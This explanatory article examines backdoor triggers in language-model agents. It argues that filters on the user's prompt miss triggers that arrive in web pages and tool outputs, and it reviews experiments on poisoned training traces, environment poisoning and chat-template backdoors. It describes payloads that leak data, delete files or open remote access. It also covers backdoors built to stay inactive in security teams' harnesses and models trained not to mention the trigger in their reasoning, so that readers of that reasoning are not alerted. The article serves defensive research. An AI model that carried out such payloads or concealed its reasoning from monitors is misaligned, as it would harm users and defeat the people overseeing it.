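# Why filtering the user's prompt misses backdoor triggers in web pages and tool outputs

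## How an agent reads its inputs, and what a backdoor trigger is

A backdoor in a language model is a conditional behaviour that someone has trained into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular word, string or image, or meets some other condition. This signal is called the trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is called the payload. Early work mostly concerned chat models that answer a single message, so the trigger had to be in that message.

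Many language models now run as agents, which means they work in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a web search or a shell command, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. This result is called an observation, and it can be a web page, a response from another program's interface (an API response), a file or a screenshot. A trigger can be in any of these, and a defence that checks only the user's message will miss it.

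### One request, followed through the loop

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find leftover TODOs, the notes that mark unfinished work in source code. The request is an example from *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoored coding agents. Assume for now that every file in the project is harmless.

An agent's context is everything the model reads before its next action, and the user's typed request is a small part of it even at the first step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the order of the context in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The context starts with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and a set of instructions for the model. It then has a description of the file and network permissions, followed by any standing instructions from the user's configuration and a note of the working directory. The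 user's request comes last.

The model can now either write a final reply or request a tool call, a structured output that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Here it requests a search for the string "TODO". The harness, the program that runs the model and executes its tool calls, performs the search, appends the output to the context, and queries the model again. The output might be a list of file names with the matching lines. Codex leaves the earlier text unchanged, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The model may then report the list and stop, or it may open a file in which a match looks ambiguous, which adds that file's text to the context too. Bolin remarks that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in this way before it returns control to the user.

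A formula for the loop appears in Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*. Their version pairs each action with the reasoning that the model writes just before it. If one symbol stands for the pair, the loop is

$$a_k \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid q,\; a_1,\dots,a_{k-1},\; o_1,\dots,o_{k-1}), \qquad o_k = O(a_k).$$

Here $q$ is the user's query, $a_k$ is the action at step $k$, and $o_k$ is the observation that the environment $O$ returns. The policy $\pi_\theta$, with model weights $\theta$, is a probability distribution over possible actions. This notation omits the system prompt and the tool definitions. Syros and colleagues include both in the whole context $c_k$, which they update as $c_{k+1} = c_k \oplus (a_k, o_k)$, where $\oplus$ means "append".

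At $k=1$ there are no observations, so the search call depends on the request and the fixed text around it. At $k=2$ the next action depends on the request, the search call and the search results. The results may run to hundreds of lines, while the programmer's request is only a few words, and anything in the results can change the probabilities of the agent's next action. The agent can't avoid this dependence because it needs the search results to do the task.

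But the same property makes an attack possible, because the model conditions its output on the observations as well as the request. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many vulnerabilities of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. Codex labels each message in its context with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) and gives tool outputs their own type. These labels indicate how much weight the model should give each item, but they don't keep anything out of the context.

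The formula somewhat simplifies what happens in long tasks. Once the context passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far, so the model then works from a condensed version of the early observations.

### What makes a backdoor

Malicious code can hide in a model file, as it can in any other software, and run when someone loads the file. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this problem, for which malware scanners exist, from tampering with the weights. A backdoor in the weights contains no code to scan for. It is a learned rule that makes the model do what the attacker chose when the trigger appears in its input.

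Researchers usually describe a backdoor by three things: the trigger, the payload and the poison rate. Let $x$ be an ordinary input and $y$ the proper output for it. A function $\tau$ puts the trigger into the input, and a function $\varphi$ turns the proper output into the payload. If $\theta_0$ denotes the weights before the attack and $\theta^*$ the weights after it, the two conditions that Syros and colleagues set for success are

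$$f(x;\theta^*) \approx f(x;\theta_0), \qquad f(\tau(x);\theta^*) = \varphi(y).$$

The first condition explains why ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor. A benchmark without the trigger measures only the left-hand equation, which the attacker has taken care to satisfy.

The poison rate $\rho$ is the number of poisoned training examples as a fraction of the clean training set. With 1,000 clean examples and a rate of 5%, the attacker supplies 50 poisoned ones. If the attacker adds these to the clean examples instead of replacing some of them, they make up 50 of 1,050, or about 4.8% of the training data. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only when they use the same base. Because the rate describes how the model was trained, only the trigger and the payload matter at run time.

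For agents, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write the backdoor as a switch between two policies:

$$\pi_{\theta'}(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{if } t \in o,\\ \pi^{\star}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The trained weights are $\theta'$, the trigger is $t$, the malicious policy is $\pi^{\dagger}$ and the normal one is $\pi^{\star}$. Here $o$ covers everything the agent sees at a step, including instructions as well as tool results. The condition $t \in o$ holds wherever the trigger appears in that material.

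If the agent runs a backdoored model and one of the lines returned by the TODO search contains a trigger, the user's request and the agent's first action are the same as before. The search results bring the trigger into the context, and at the second step the model switches to its malicious policy. In the scenario Syros and colleagues describe, the model makes an extra tool call alongside its benign work. The call is valid, so the harness executes it like any other, and the model mentions only the TODOs in its final reply.

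An agent's backdoor differs most from a chatbot's in its payload. A chatbot's payload is text, while an agent's can be a command, a change to a file or a network request, and the agent's privileges limit the damage. The agent may also complete its task correctly. Yang and colleagues describe a translation agent that always calls one particular translation tool and still returns a correct translation, so someone who checked only the final answer would find nothing wrong.

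According to NIST's glossary, a trigger must be rare in normal operation, because frequent activation would degrade the model and make users suspicious. Yang and colleagues instead chose common words, so that ordinary users would set off the backdoor without knowing it, to the attacker's profit. In one of their designs the trigger is "sneakers" in the user's request, and in another it is the brand name "Adidas" in a shopping agent's search results. An attacker who plans sabotage wants a rare trigger so that the backdoor stays inactive during testing, while one who wants to steer purchases needs it to activate often and can accept some risk of discovery. A trigger doesn't have to be a particular word or phrase, and Syros and colleagues cite a backdoor that responds to the length of the input.

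Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger could still activate the backdoor at high rates. In some models, a single token of the original (a unit of text, often a word or part of a word) was enough. The condition $t \in o$ is therefore a simplification of how real models behave, and a blocklist containing the exact trigger string could still miss variants that work.

### How a backdoor reaches a deployed model

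To create a backdoor, an attacker must influence the training data or the model itself. NIST calls the first data poisoning and the second model poisoning. Developers of large models gather text from many public sources, which gives an attacker many places to plant examples. Agent developers often fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further, on recorded traces of agents at work, which may come from an outside supplier. Boisvert and colleagues treat a supplier who adds poisoned traces to the collection as one of three threats.

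Their second threat is a base model that already contains a backdoor when the developer downloads it. Syros and colleagues study a similar threat, in which the attacker fine-tunes a model and publishes the resulting checkpoint, a saved set of weights, with a harmless-looking claim about what it does well. After publication, the attacker has no control over the checkpoint, including who downloads it and which harness runs it, so the backdoor has to stay dormant under ordinary use and still work when the trigger appears. Nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code, and Syros and colleagues note that there is no established procedure for certifying a checkpoint as clean. Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor, since NIST points to research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

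The third threat is specific to agents. Developers sometimes record a strong "teacher" model working in a live environment and train a cheaper model on the recordings. An attacker who controls a web page that the teacher visits can plant a trigger on it, along with instructions that make the teacher misbehave. The recording then pairs the trigger with the bad action, and the cheaper model learns the association without the attacker ever touching the training set directly.

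### The difference from indirect prompt injection

The planted instructions in that last case are an indirect prompt injection, which can also reach agents through web pages and tool outputs and is easily confused with a backdoor. In the TODO example, an injection might be a comment in a source file that tells the agent to upload the project somewhere. It can work on a model that nobody has tampered with, provided that the model takes the comment for an instruction and obeys, so the attack depends on what the text means. A backdoor trigger in the same comment could be a meaningless identifier, because the response is already in the model's weights. NIST distinguishes the two by what the attacker controls, which is a resource the model reads in an injection and the training data or the model itself in a backdoor. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division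 based on what causes the harm. It reviews 98 sources and classifies 57 of 284 attacks as prompt injection and the hijacking of actions, and 19 as backdoors and other compromises that wait for a trigger. The distinction matters for defence because a detector that looks for instructions can miss a trigger, which may not contain any.

### Surprisal, perplexity and the error rates

Some detectors ignore meaning and ask how predictable a text is. The basic quantity is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to a token in view of the tokens before it:

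$$s(w_i) = -\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Perplexity turns the average surprisal of a whole text back into an ordinary number:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = 2^{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(w_i)}.$$

If a model gives the four tokens of a comment probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprisals are 1, 2, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2, so the perplexity is $2^2 = 4$, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If an odd string of probability 1/1024 replaces the last token, the surprisals become 1, 2, 2 and 10, the average rises to 3.75, and the perplexity is about 13.5. Both measures depend on the model that computes them and on the preceding text. They measure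 how unexpected a token is, not whether it is dangerous, so a brand name in a list of shopping results may have low surprisal and still be a trigger.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the agent carries out the payload, but researchers count it differently. Boisvert and colleagues count the tasks in which the agent sends data to the attacker's address. Syros and colleagues require that the payload take effect, and they leave out trials in which the agent never encountered the trigger. Leaving those trials out can change the result substantially. In one set of 20 runs by Syros and colleagues, the agent encountered the trigger in 13 and the attack succeeded in 10 of those, which is 76.9% by their definition but 50% of all runs. The 50% figure is lower because it also reflects how often the agent reads the file containing the trigger.

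A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Even a low rate can be a problem for an agent. If a detector flags 1% of clean observations and a task involves 100 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63%, assuming independent errors. Syros and colleagues also report a "false-trigger rate", which is easy to confuse with the false positive rate. It measures how often a backdoored model emits its payload when no trigger is present, so it describes the model rather than a detector.

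## What a prompt-side defence inspects and what it never sees

A prompt-side defence inspects only the user's message, and it runs before the agent takes its first action. A good one may find a trigger in that message, but no prompt-side defence can find a trigger in a search result that the agent hasn't requested yet. A detector's error rates describe its performance only on the text it receives, so they don't count triggers that arrive later.

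### What each kind of defence reads

Prompt-side defences mostly score how unlikely the user's message is, search it for known triggers, rewrite it, or have a second model judge it.

Perplexity scoring is the simplest prompt-side defence. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a typical version as a baseline in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They computed the perplexity of "the user message alone" under GPT-2, a small language model, leaving out the system prompt, the model's answer and the chat template, which is the program that formats a conversation for the model. The filter flags any message that scores above a threshold. It was originally designed to catch adversarial suffixes, odd strings that an attacker adds to the end of a prompt, so the prompt was the right place to look.

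A finer version called ONION scores one word at a time. For a message $x$ and a word $w$, the score is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) - \mathrm{PPL}(x \setminus w),$$

the amount by which perplexity falls when the word is gone. Take the four-token comment from the earlier example, which had a perplexity of about 13.5 with an odd string at the end. Without the string the perplexity is about 3.2, so the string scores roughly 10.3. The ordinary token that it replaced would have scored 0.8.

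Other detectors query the protected model itself. STRIP, as Wang and colleagues adapted it, makes 50 copies of the prompt and replaces half of the user's tokens in each with tokens from other prompts. If the model's predictions stay confident, something in the prompt may be controlling them. Wang and colleagues' own detector, UNMASK, hides one prompt token at a time and measures how much the predicted answer changes and how well the surrounding words predict the hidden token. It assumes that a trigger strongly affects the answer but has little connection to the words around it. UNMASK requires full access to the model's weights, but it tests only tokens from the prompt.

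Trigger matching compares the message with a list of suspected triggers, and a guard model is a second language model that reads the message and returns a verdict. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. Its guard, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, uses a list of candidate triggers that the backdoored model helped to produce. It looks for exact matches, including a candidate's words scattered through the message, and for text with a similar meaning. It ignores whether the request is harmful. Its instructions begin "Inspect user prompts ONLY for the presence of backdoor trigger candidates", where "ONLY" restricts what the guard looks for. The guard checks only the user's message because its prompt has one slot for the list and one for that message, but none for a system prompt or a tool output.

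A paraphrasing defence uses another model to rewrite the user's message, rather than classify it, before the agent reads it, in the hope that the exact trigger words won't survive. This can work only when the trigger depends on wording. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave a tool-calling agent backdoors triggered by French, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, or by a formal, bureaucratic style. Paraphrasing a French request in French would leave the trigger intact.

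### The coverage argument

In the earlier example of the coding agent's TODO search, one line of the results contains a trigger. The argument that a prompt-side defence can't help here has three premises.

The defence computes a score $D(q)$ from the user's query $q$ alone and flags the query when the score exceeds a threshold $c$. Running the defence again at every step gives the same result, because $q$ stays the same throughout the task.

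The agent's action, on the other hand, depends on the observations as well as the query, as the loop formula shows.

The last premise is that the trigger is in one of those observations, not in $q$. Yang and colleagues formalise this case. In their attack through observations, the query stays as the user wrote it, and the malicious behaviour can't begin before the second action. When the defence runs, the agent hasn't yet chosen the action that will retrieve the text containing the trigger.

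It follows that the defence gives the same verdict whether or not a trigger is on its way. Let $Z=1$ if a trigger arrives in an observation during the task and $Z=0$ if none does. If the same queries occur in both groups equally often, then for every threshold $c$

$$P(D(q) > c \mid Z=1) = P(D(q) > c \mid Z=0).$$

The left side is the detection rate and the right side is the false positive rate. A defence that flags 5% of clean tasks will therefore flag 5% of triggered ones, and changing the threshold raises or lowers both rates together. Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. When both scores come from the same distribution, neither is more likely to be higher, so the AUROC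 is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

For each setting, Wang and colleagues' test data contained 100 prompts with triggers and 100 clean prompts, made by deleting the trigger from each so that topic and phrasing would be the same in both groups. Their models answer a single prompt and aren't agents, so the trigger is always in the prompt. If someone repeated the experiment with an agent and moved the trigger to a web page, the two sets of prompts would be identical, and nothing computed from them could tell the sets apart.

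A better detector wouldn't solve this problem. UNMASK caught 99.3% of triggered prompts on average at a 5% false positive rate, and Shen and colleagues report accuracies between 89% and 100% for their guard on five backdoors, but both results are for triggers in the prompt. If the trigger were in an observation, both detectors would do no better than chance. Access to the model's weights wouldn't help UNMASK, because it works by hiding prompt tokens and none of them is the trigger.

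Missing the trigger would also prevent repairs that depend on it. Wang and colleagues use the trigger that UNMASK finds to fine-tune the backdoor away, which cut the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%. If triggers reach the agent only through its observations, a detector that inspects only prompts won't find the trigger this fine-tuning needs.

Paraphrasing changes the user's query $q$ to $g(q)$ but doesn't rewrite the agent's observations, so a trigger in a web page still reaches the model unaltered. The new wording might by chance lead the agent to a different search and so to a different page, but it could as easily lead the agent to a trigger as away from one.

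The AUROC of 0.5 assumes that the user's query doesn't affect whether a trigger arrives, but sometimes it does. In Yang and colleagues' shopping example, people who ask for sneakers will meet the trigger "Adidas" more often than people who ask for lamps. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, 100 are for sneakers, and the agent encounters the trigger while handling 30 of those and 9 of the other 900. A filter that flags every sneaker request then catches 30 of the 39 triggered tasks, or 77%, with a false positive rate of 7%. Its AUROC is about 0.85.

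The filter has learned only which requests lead to shops that stock Adidas. It blocks every request to buy sneakers, and 70 of the 100 requests it blocks would have met no trigger. An operator could reasonably use such a rule to decide which tasks need closer supervision. But it is useless for finding triggers, because it does no better than chance at telling which of two tasks with the same query will meet one.

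### Cases that test the argument

The premises concern where the text is when the defence runs, so awkward cases arise when the text moves.

When a user copies a whole web page into the prompt and asks for a summary, the page becomes part of $q$. If the page contains a trigger, the defence receives it and the coverage argument doesn't apply. The same is true if the operator's software fetches a document and inserts it into the user's message before the defence runs. But the defence must then find a few tokens in a long text, which is much harder than checking a one-line request.

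A prompt-side defence can still catch a backdoor that delays its harm, provided the trigger is in the user's request. Yang and colleagues describe an agent whose task is to delete one file. The request contains the trigger, but the agent first lists the directory, as it should, and only then deletes everything inside.

Role labels can make it unclear which text a defence inspects. If a harness, unlike Codex, appends tool outputs to the context as user messages, a defence that runs on every message with the user label will inspect them too. It then works as an observation filter, and the coverage argument no longer applies. However, its threshold may be badly off for tool outputs. Wang and colleagues, for example, set theirs using 50 clean prompts, and a search result doesn't look much like a typed request. If the defence runs only on what the person typed, the label makes no difference, and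 the defence still misses triggers in tool outputs.

Some triggers are in the system prompt. Huang and colleagues' threat model allows a trigger in the user's request, the system context or the state of the environment. Their triggers include place names such as Reykjavik and a range of IP addresses. One backdoor that Shen and colleagues tested responds to the phrase "Current year: 2024". In their tests the phrase was in the coding request, but an operator's software can also fill in a date automatically. A defence that reads only the user's message misses the city, address or year if it comes from a field in the system prompt.

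Here the operator could easily close the gap by having the defence read the system prompt too, since it exists before the agent's first action. This would probably help little, because "Reykjavik" is a normal entry in a location field. The defence would have no grounds to flag the name unless it was on its list, and in that case it would flag every user in the city.

The coverage argument also doesn't rule out that prompt-side defences help against some agent backdoors that use the environment. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained shopping agents to buy the most expensive item after seeing three triggers in order. The first is a rare string in the user's request, and the other two are in the pages the agent visits next. When all three were present, the four text models they tested took the final malicious step in 95% to 100% of trials. When only the string in the request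 was missing, they took it in 0% to 1%.

A prompt filter that removed the string would therefore stop almost every attack, even though it never inspects the other two triggers. If it caught the string in 80% of requests, the attack success rate would fall to roughly 20%. However, Qiu and colleagues didn't test such a filter, and they chose to make the attack depend on the prompt. They trained the models on broken chains, with a step back as the correct response, so that a missing trigger would halt the attack. An attacker who expected a prompt filter could use an ordinary word as the first trigger or put no trigger in the prompt. Many attackers would have to do the latter, because they have no way to get a string into the user's request.

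### A backdoor in the chat template

Inspecting tool outputs instead of the prompt would still miss the attack described in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026).

Many openly distributed model files include a chat template along with the weights. On every call, the template turns the list of messages into the single sequence of tokens that the model reads. Fogel and colleagues altered the template but not the weights. When the latest user message contains a chosen phrase, the altered template inserts the attacker's instructions ahead of the operator's system prompt. Otherwise it produces the same output as the original. The condition is in the template and nothing has been trained into the model, so this isn't a backdoor in the sense used so far. The model merely follows an instruction that appears to come from a high authority.

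The attack cut average accuracy on factual questions across eighteen models from about 90% to 15% when the altered template and the phrase were both present. Accuracy barely changed when only one of them was present.

Fogel and colleagues then tested three models as agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark that normally tests indirect prompt injection by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and web pages. They put the trigger phrase in the user's task, and the template delivered the payload. The attack succeeded in 61% of cases with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the phrase, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. The low rate for Qwen3-8B is not very reassuring, because in most of the failed attacks the model had either thought only about the user's task or run out of tokens while still reasoning.

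Fogel and colleagues also turned on one of AgentDojo's defences, spotlighting with delimiters, which marks tool outputs so that the model can distinguish them from instructions. It made no measurable difference. They did not test a filter that removes suspicious content from tool outputs, but they argue that it would also fail because the payload is never in those outputs. This is clearly right for the benchmark, where the trigger was in the user's request and the payload was in the system message.

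On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack succeeded in 83% of cases with Mistral-8B and no defence. Two defences that change how the prompt is assembled, delimiters and sandwich prevention, reduced this only to 79% and 82%. A third, instructional prevention, reduced it to 36%, but the agent also failed every legitimate task. The claim that the attack bypasses every defence tested is therefore only slightly too strong.

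A prompt-side defence would have received the trigger in these benchmarks, but the trigger was a polite request to complete the task carefully, and the defence would need that exact phrase on its list to flag it. The payload is easier to recognise, but the template adds it after a filter on the user's message has finished, so a defence would have to inspect the formatted prompt to catch it. Comparing the template with the original publisher's copy would also expose the change, without having to recognise the trigger or the payload.

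In a separate demonstration with a shopping agent, the trigger came from the environment instead. The altered template responded to the ordinary labels of a payment form, which entered the conversation when the agent reached the checkout page. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the buyer's card details to a test server and then completed the purchase as normal. In the three trials where it never reached a checkout, it sent nothing. A filter on the page could have read those labels, but almost any checkout page has the same ones.

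A defence could instead filter everything the model reads, meaning the formatted system prompt, the user's message and each observation before it enters the context. This would fully answer the coverage argument, because the verdict would no longer depend on $q$ alone, but the verdict could still be wrong. When Wang and colleagues checked whether prompt length affected UNMASK's false positives, their longest prompt had 128 tokens to test, and UNMASK runs the model on one extra copy of the prompt for each of those tokens. A single web page can be many times that length, and an agent may read dozens in one task. It is unclear whether detectors built for short requests can still detect a trigger in a web page without also flagging many ordinary pages.

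## Experiments with triggers placed in observations

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether models act on triggers in their observations. They train a backdoor into a model, put the trigger where the agent will read it, and count how often the agent carries out the payload. Models might well ignore such triggers, since a trigger in a search result reaches the model later than one in the user's request and has much more text around it. If they did, it would matter little in practice that prompt filters don't check observations.

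### The first experiments, in 2024

Yang and colleagues built the shopping agent from the earlier "Adidas" example with LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model. They fine-tuned it on AgentInstruct, a collection of recorded agent traces that includes about 350 from a simulated online shop called WebShop. They added up to 50 poisoned traces to this data. In each one, the agent searches for sneakers normally, but if the results include an Adidas pair, it buys that pair even when another would suit the request better. Fifty poisoned traces made up 12.5% of the shopping data and 2.6% of all the training data.

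The test used 100 requests for sneakers, chosen so that a normal search would return at least one Adidas product. With 50 poisoned traces in training, the model chose Adidas in 78% of cases, which is the attack success rate. Two clean models did so in 7% and 9% of cases, presumably because Adidas is sometimes a reasonable choice. The backdoor therefore accounts for about 70 of the 78 percentage points.

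In a parallel experiment the trigger was the word "sneakers" in the user's request, and the attack success rate with 50 poisoned traces was 100%. Yang and colleagues conclude that a trigger in an observation is harder for a model to learn than one in the query. But the two backdoors also had different payloads. With the trigger in the query, the agent added "Adidas" to its first search and then chose only among Adidas products, whereas with the trigger in the results it had to pick the Adidas pair out of a mixed list. Some of the 22-point gap may come from the second payload being harder to learn, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger's position.

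The backdoor did no visible harm to the agent's performance on requests unrelated to sneakers. WebShop gives each purchase a reward based on how well it fits the request. The backdoored agent averaged 65 on these requests, compared with 59 and 62 for the clean models. On sneaker requests it averaged 40, compared with 64 and 55. An operator could have noticed this drop only by testing the agent on sneaker requests.

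Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), who are not the group that built UNMASK, used the same collection of traces in *BadAgent*. They call an attack active if the attacker types the trigger into the agent's instructions, and passive if the trigger is in the environment. They tried the passive attack on a shopping agent, which learned to buy one particular product whenever that product appeared, and on a web-navigation agent, which learned to click an invisible button embedded in a page.

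Across three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters and two fine-tuning methods, the passive attack succeeded in 94.4% to 100% of shopping trials and 91.4% to 100% of navigation trials. Without the trigger, the rate was 0%. The active attack, tested on an agent that runs operating-system commands, succeeded in 85% to 100% of trials. In these experiments, triggers in the environment worked at least as well as triggers in the instructions, although the two attacks were again tested on different tasks.

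These rates come from much heavier poisoning than Yang and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues describe poisoning 50% of the training data, but a later table labels some of the same results 100%. At the lowest share in that table, 20%, the passive attack still succeeded in 86.1% to 100% of trials. The test sets were small. The shopping set was a tenth of some 350 traces, or about 35 tasks, so a single failure changes the rate by almost three percentage points.

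In all of these passive attacks, the payload acted on the trigger itself. The agent bought the product or clicked the button that set off the backdoor. This is easier to learn than an unrelated action set off by a hidden signal, because the model only has to learn a strong preference for something it sees.

### Leaking data after a few poisoned demonstrations

Boisvert and colleagues separated the trigger from the payload in experiments on two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent handles customer-service requests by calling tools, and the trigger was a bland privacy notice inside a customer record that a lookup tool returned. In WebArena, an agent carries out tasks on websites, and the trigger was a hidden element in the accessibility tree, the simplified text version of a page that the agent reads. A human visitor wouldn't see this element. The payload in both benchmarks was a call that sent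 the customer's details or the user's goal to an outside server.

The reported summary figure is a success rate of over 80% after a small number of poisoned demonstrations, but the detailed results show a sharp threshold. In τ-Bench, which had roughly 4,000 training samples, poisoning 40 had no effect and poisoning 80 produced a success rate of 1%, but poisoning 100 produced 97%. In WebArena, about 225 poisoned samples was the smallest number with any effect, and 454, or 1% of the data, produced a success rate of 99.1%.

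Using a larger model didn't prevent the leaks. With 200 poisoned samples, versions of Qwen-2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all leaked data in about 99.7% of τ-Bench tasks. The smallest version, with 3 billion parameters, leaked data in 47%, so the figure of over 80% doesn't hold for every model tested.

The wording of the trigger made a large difference in WebArena. When 5% of the data was poisoned, a 100-token trigger that read like normal accessibility text succeeded in 98.2% of tasks, while a trigger of the same length made of random-looking request and session identifiers succeeded in 8.4%. Poisoning 25% of the data raised the random trigger's success rate to only 59% and cut the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 21.6% to 11.4%. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that random strings are harder to learn because they lack the patterns of natural language. If that is right,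 an attacker who can poison only a little data has a reason to choose an ordinary-looking trigger, which is also harder to notice.

Using the trigger to send the agent to a website the attacker controlled was less reliable and more conspicuous than using it to steal data. The redirection succeeded 69% of the time, and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. Leaving the site where it is working usually ends the agent's task, whereas sending data to a server takes one extra call, after which the agent can return to its work.

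### Environment poisoning

Boisvert and colleagues also tested what they call environment poisoning, the attack described earlier in which an attacker who controls only a web page or a tool corrupts the demonstrations that a teacher model records for a cheaper student.

The web experiment used an existing method to collect demonstrations without human supervision. Hundreds of explorer agents, all running Llama-3.1-70B but assigned different personalities, browsed websites for up to 40 steps. After every four steps, another copy of the model read a summary of what the explorer had done and wrote a goal that would explain it. A third copy then scored how much sense the trace made as an attempt at that goal, and the pipeline kept only traces with high scores.

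The attacker inserted a block of text into some of the pages, with an instruction to leak data. When an explorer followed the instruction, its trace recorded both the page and the harmful call. Some of these traces passed both the labelling and the scoring because the rest of the browsing looked sensible. The final training set had about 54,000 samples, of which 1,242 (2.3%) contained the harmful action. In the τ-Bench version, the attacker controlled a tool that appeared to log compliance information and put the instruction in the tool's return value. Of the 4,000 samples in this version, 200 were poisoned.

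After fine-tuning, the student leaked data in 100% of τ-Bench tasks and 91.65% of WebArena tasks when the same text appeared again. Its task success rate also rose, from 22.6% to 43.8% in τ-Bench and from 0.6% to 16.3% in WebArena, so a developer who looked only at those scores would be satisfied with the training data.

This could be prompt injection, since the text that activates the student is the injected instruction itself. Boisvert and colleagues checked by giving the same text to the student before fine-tuning, and it obeyed in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. Training on the contaminated traces thus made an existing weakness far worse. But the experiment doesn't show that a student would learn to respond to a meaningless trigger without the instruction beside it. The text used here still contains an instruction that a detector could look for.

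The baseline is also weak. A model that completes 0.6% of its web tasks may fail to follow an injected instruction because it can't operate the browser properly. Some of the increase might therefore come from learning to use the tools, so a student trained on clean traces would have been a better comparison.

### Coding agents in unfamiliar repositories

Boisvert and colleagues mostly tested their agents in the same shop or on the same websites that the training data came from. An attacker who publishes a backdoored model can't count on people using it in the same environments it was trained on, so Syros and colleagues tested their coding agents in five public software repositories that weren't used in training.

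The experiments used two backdoored reasoning models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. The trigger was a made-up keyword, and the three payloads were deleting the agent's working files, installing a hook that leaked later commands to an outside server, and opening the machine to remote access. In each repository, the agent received a harmless task that would normally lead it to the trigger, which appeared either as a file name or as text inside a file. Each combination of model, payload and poison rate had 20 runs per repository with the trigger and 20 without, and each run was limited to 30 turns and ten minutes.

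At a poison rate of 50%, the average attack success rate across the repositories was between 84.1% and 94.8%, depending on the model and payload. At 25%, it was between 32.7% and 63.4%. But on held-out tasks of the same kind as the training data, the success rate at 25% was between 85.9% and 100%, so a test on such tasks would have greatly overestimated how well the weaker backdoor worked elsewhere.

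Success rates also differ greatly between repositories, which the averages don't show. The table gives each repository's mean success rate across both models and all three payloads, calculated from the results of Syros and colleagues.

| Repository | The agent's task | Location of the trigger | Success at 25% poison rate | Success at 50% poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left-pad | List and explain the files | File name | 28% | 73% |
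| isarray | Summarise the project | File content | 77% | 100% |
| typer | Find and carry out marked comments | File content | 88% | 100% |
| dotenv | Describe how the tests are organised | File name | 52% | 91% |
| cli-spinners | Report the version and purpose | File content | 12% | 83% |

In both isarray and cli-spinners, the agent read the keyword in a file it opened. At the lower poison rate, the backdoor usually worked in isarray but usually failed in cli-spinners, so the trigger's location doesn't explain the difference. The smaller model read the keyword in all 60 of its cli-spinners runs at that rate and never produced a payload. A trigger that reaches the context may therefore have no effect, and the experiment doesn't show why.

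False triggering was rare. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model, payload and poison rate, the agent never produced the payload in 100 clean runs. In the other combination, it produced the payload in 5 of 100 clean runs, all of them among the 20 runs in a single repository. Zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, but if a popular model had such a rate, users would discover the backdoor fairly soon.

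The success rate also varied with the harness. Syros and colleagues recorded the training traces in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one comparison at the 50% poison rate, the smaller model's success rate was 97% in Claude Code, 74% in an open-source harness called Pi and 37.3% in Codex. The larger model's rates were 91%, 77% and 63%. They attribute the drop in Codex to its different format for shell commands, which requires the model to write the harmful call in a form that did not appear in training.

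An attacker can also create this dependence deliberately. Syros and colleagues trained versions that respond to the keyword only if the harness offers a particular tool found in Claude Code. With the tool available, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of trials on the smaller model and 95% on the larger. When they removed the tool or switched to Pi, the success rate was 0% for both. A security team that tested such a model in its own harness without that tool would probably conclude that the model was safe, even if the team used the correct trigger.

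Benchmark scores were a less consistent sign of the backdoor. Implanting it lowered both models' scores on ordinary coding tasks, and Syros and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on clean tasks to restore them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the smaller model fell from 42.9% to 38.1% and recovered to 40.9%, while its attack success rate rose slightly, from 94.8% to 96.2%. On a second benchmark, which uses terminal tasks, it ended above the original model. The larger model fell from 54.3% to 47.4% on SWE-bench Verified and stayed at 47.3% after the repair, mostly because it ran out of time more often. The claim that the repair recovers most or all of the lost performance holds for the larger model only if timed-out runs are excluded.

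The backdoored models also acknowledged the trigger in their written reasoning before acting on it, so someone who read these agents' reasoning could have caught the attack. When Syros and colleagues trained versions without these acknowledgements, the attack's success rate in the five repositories dropped to 1% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger. However, they cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless, so reading the reasoning may not expose later attacks.

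### What "persistence" measures in BackdoorAgent

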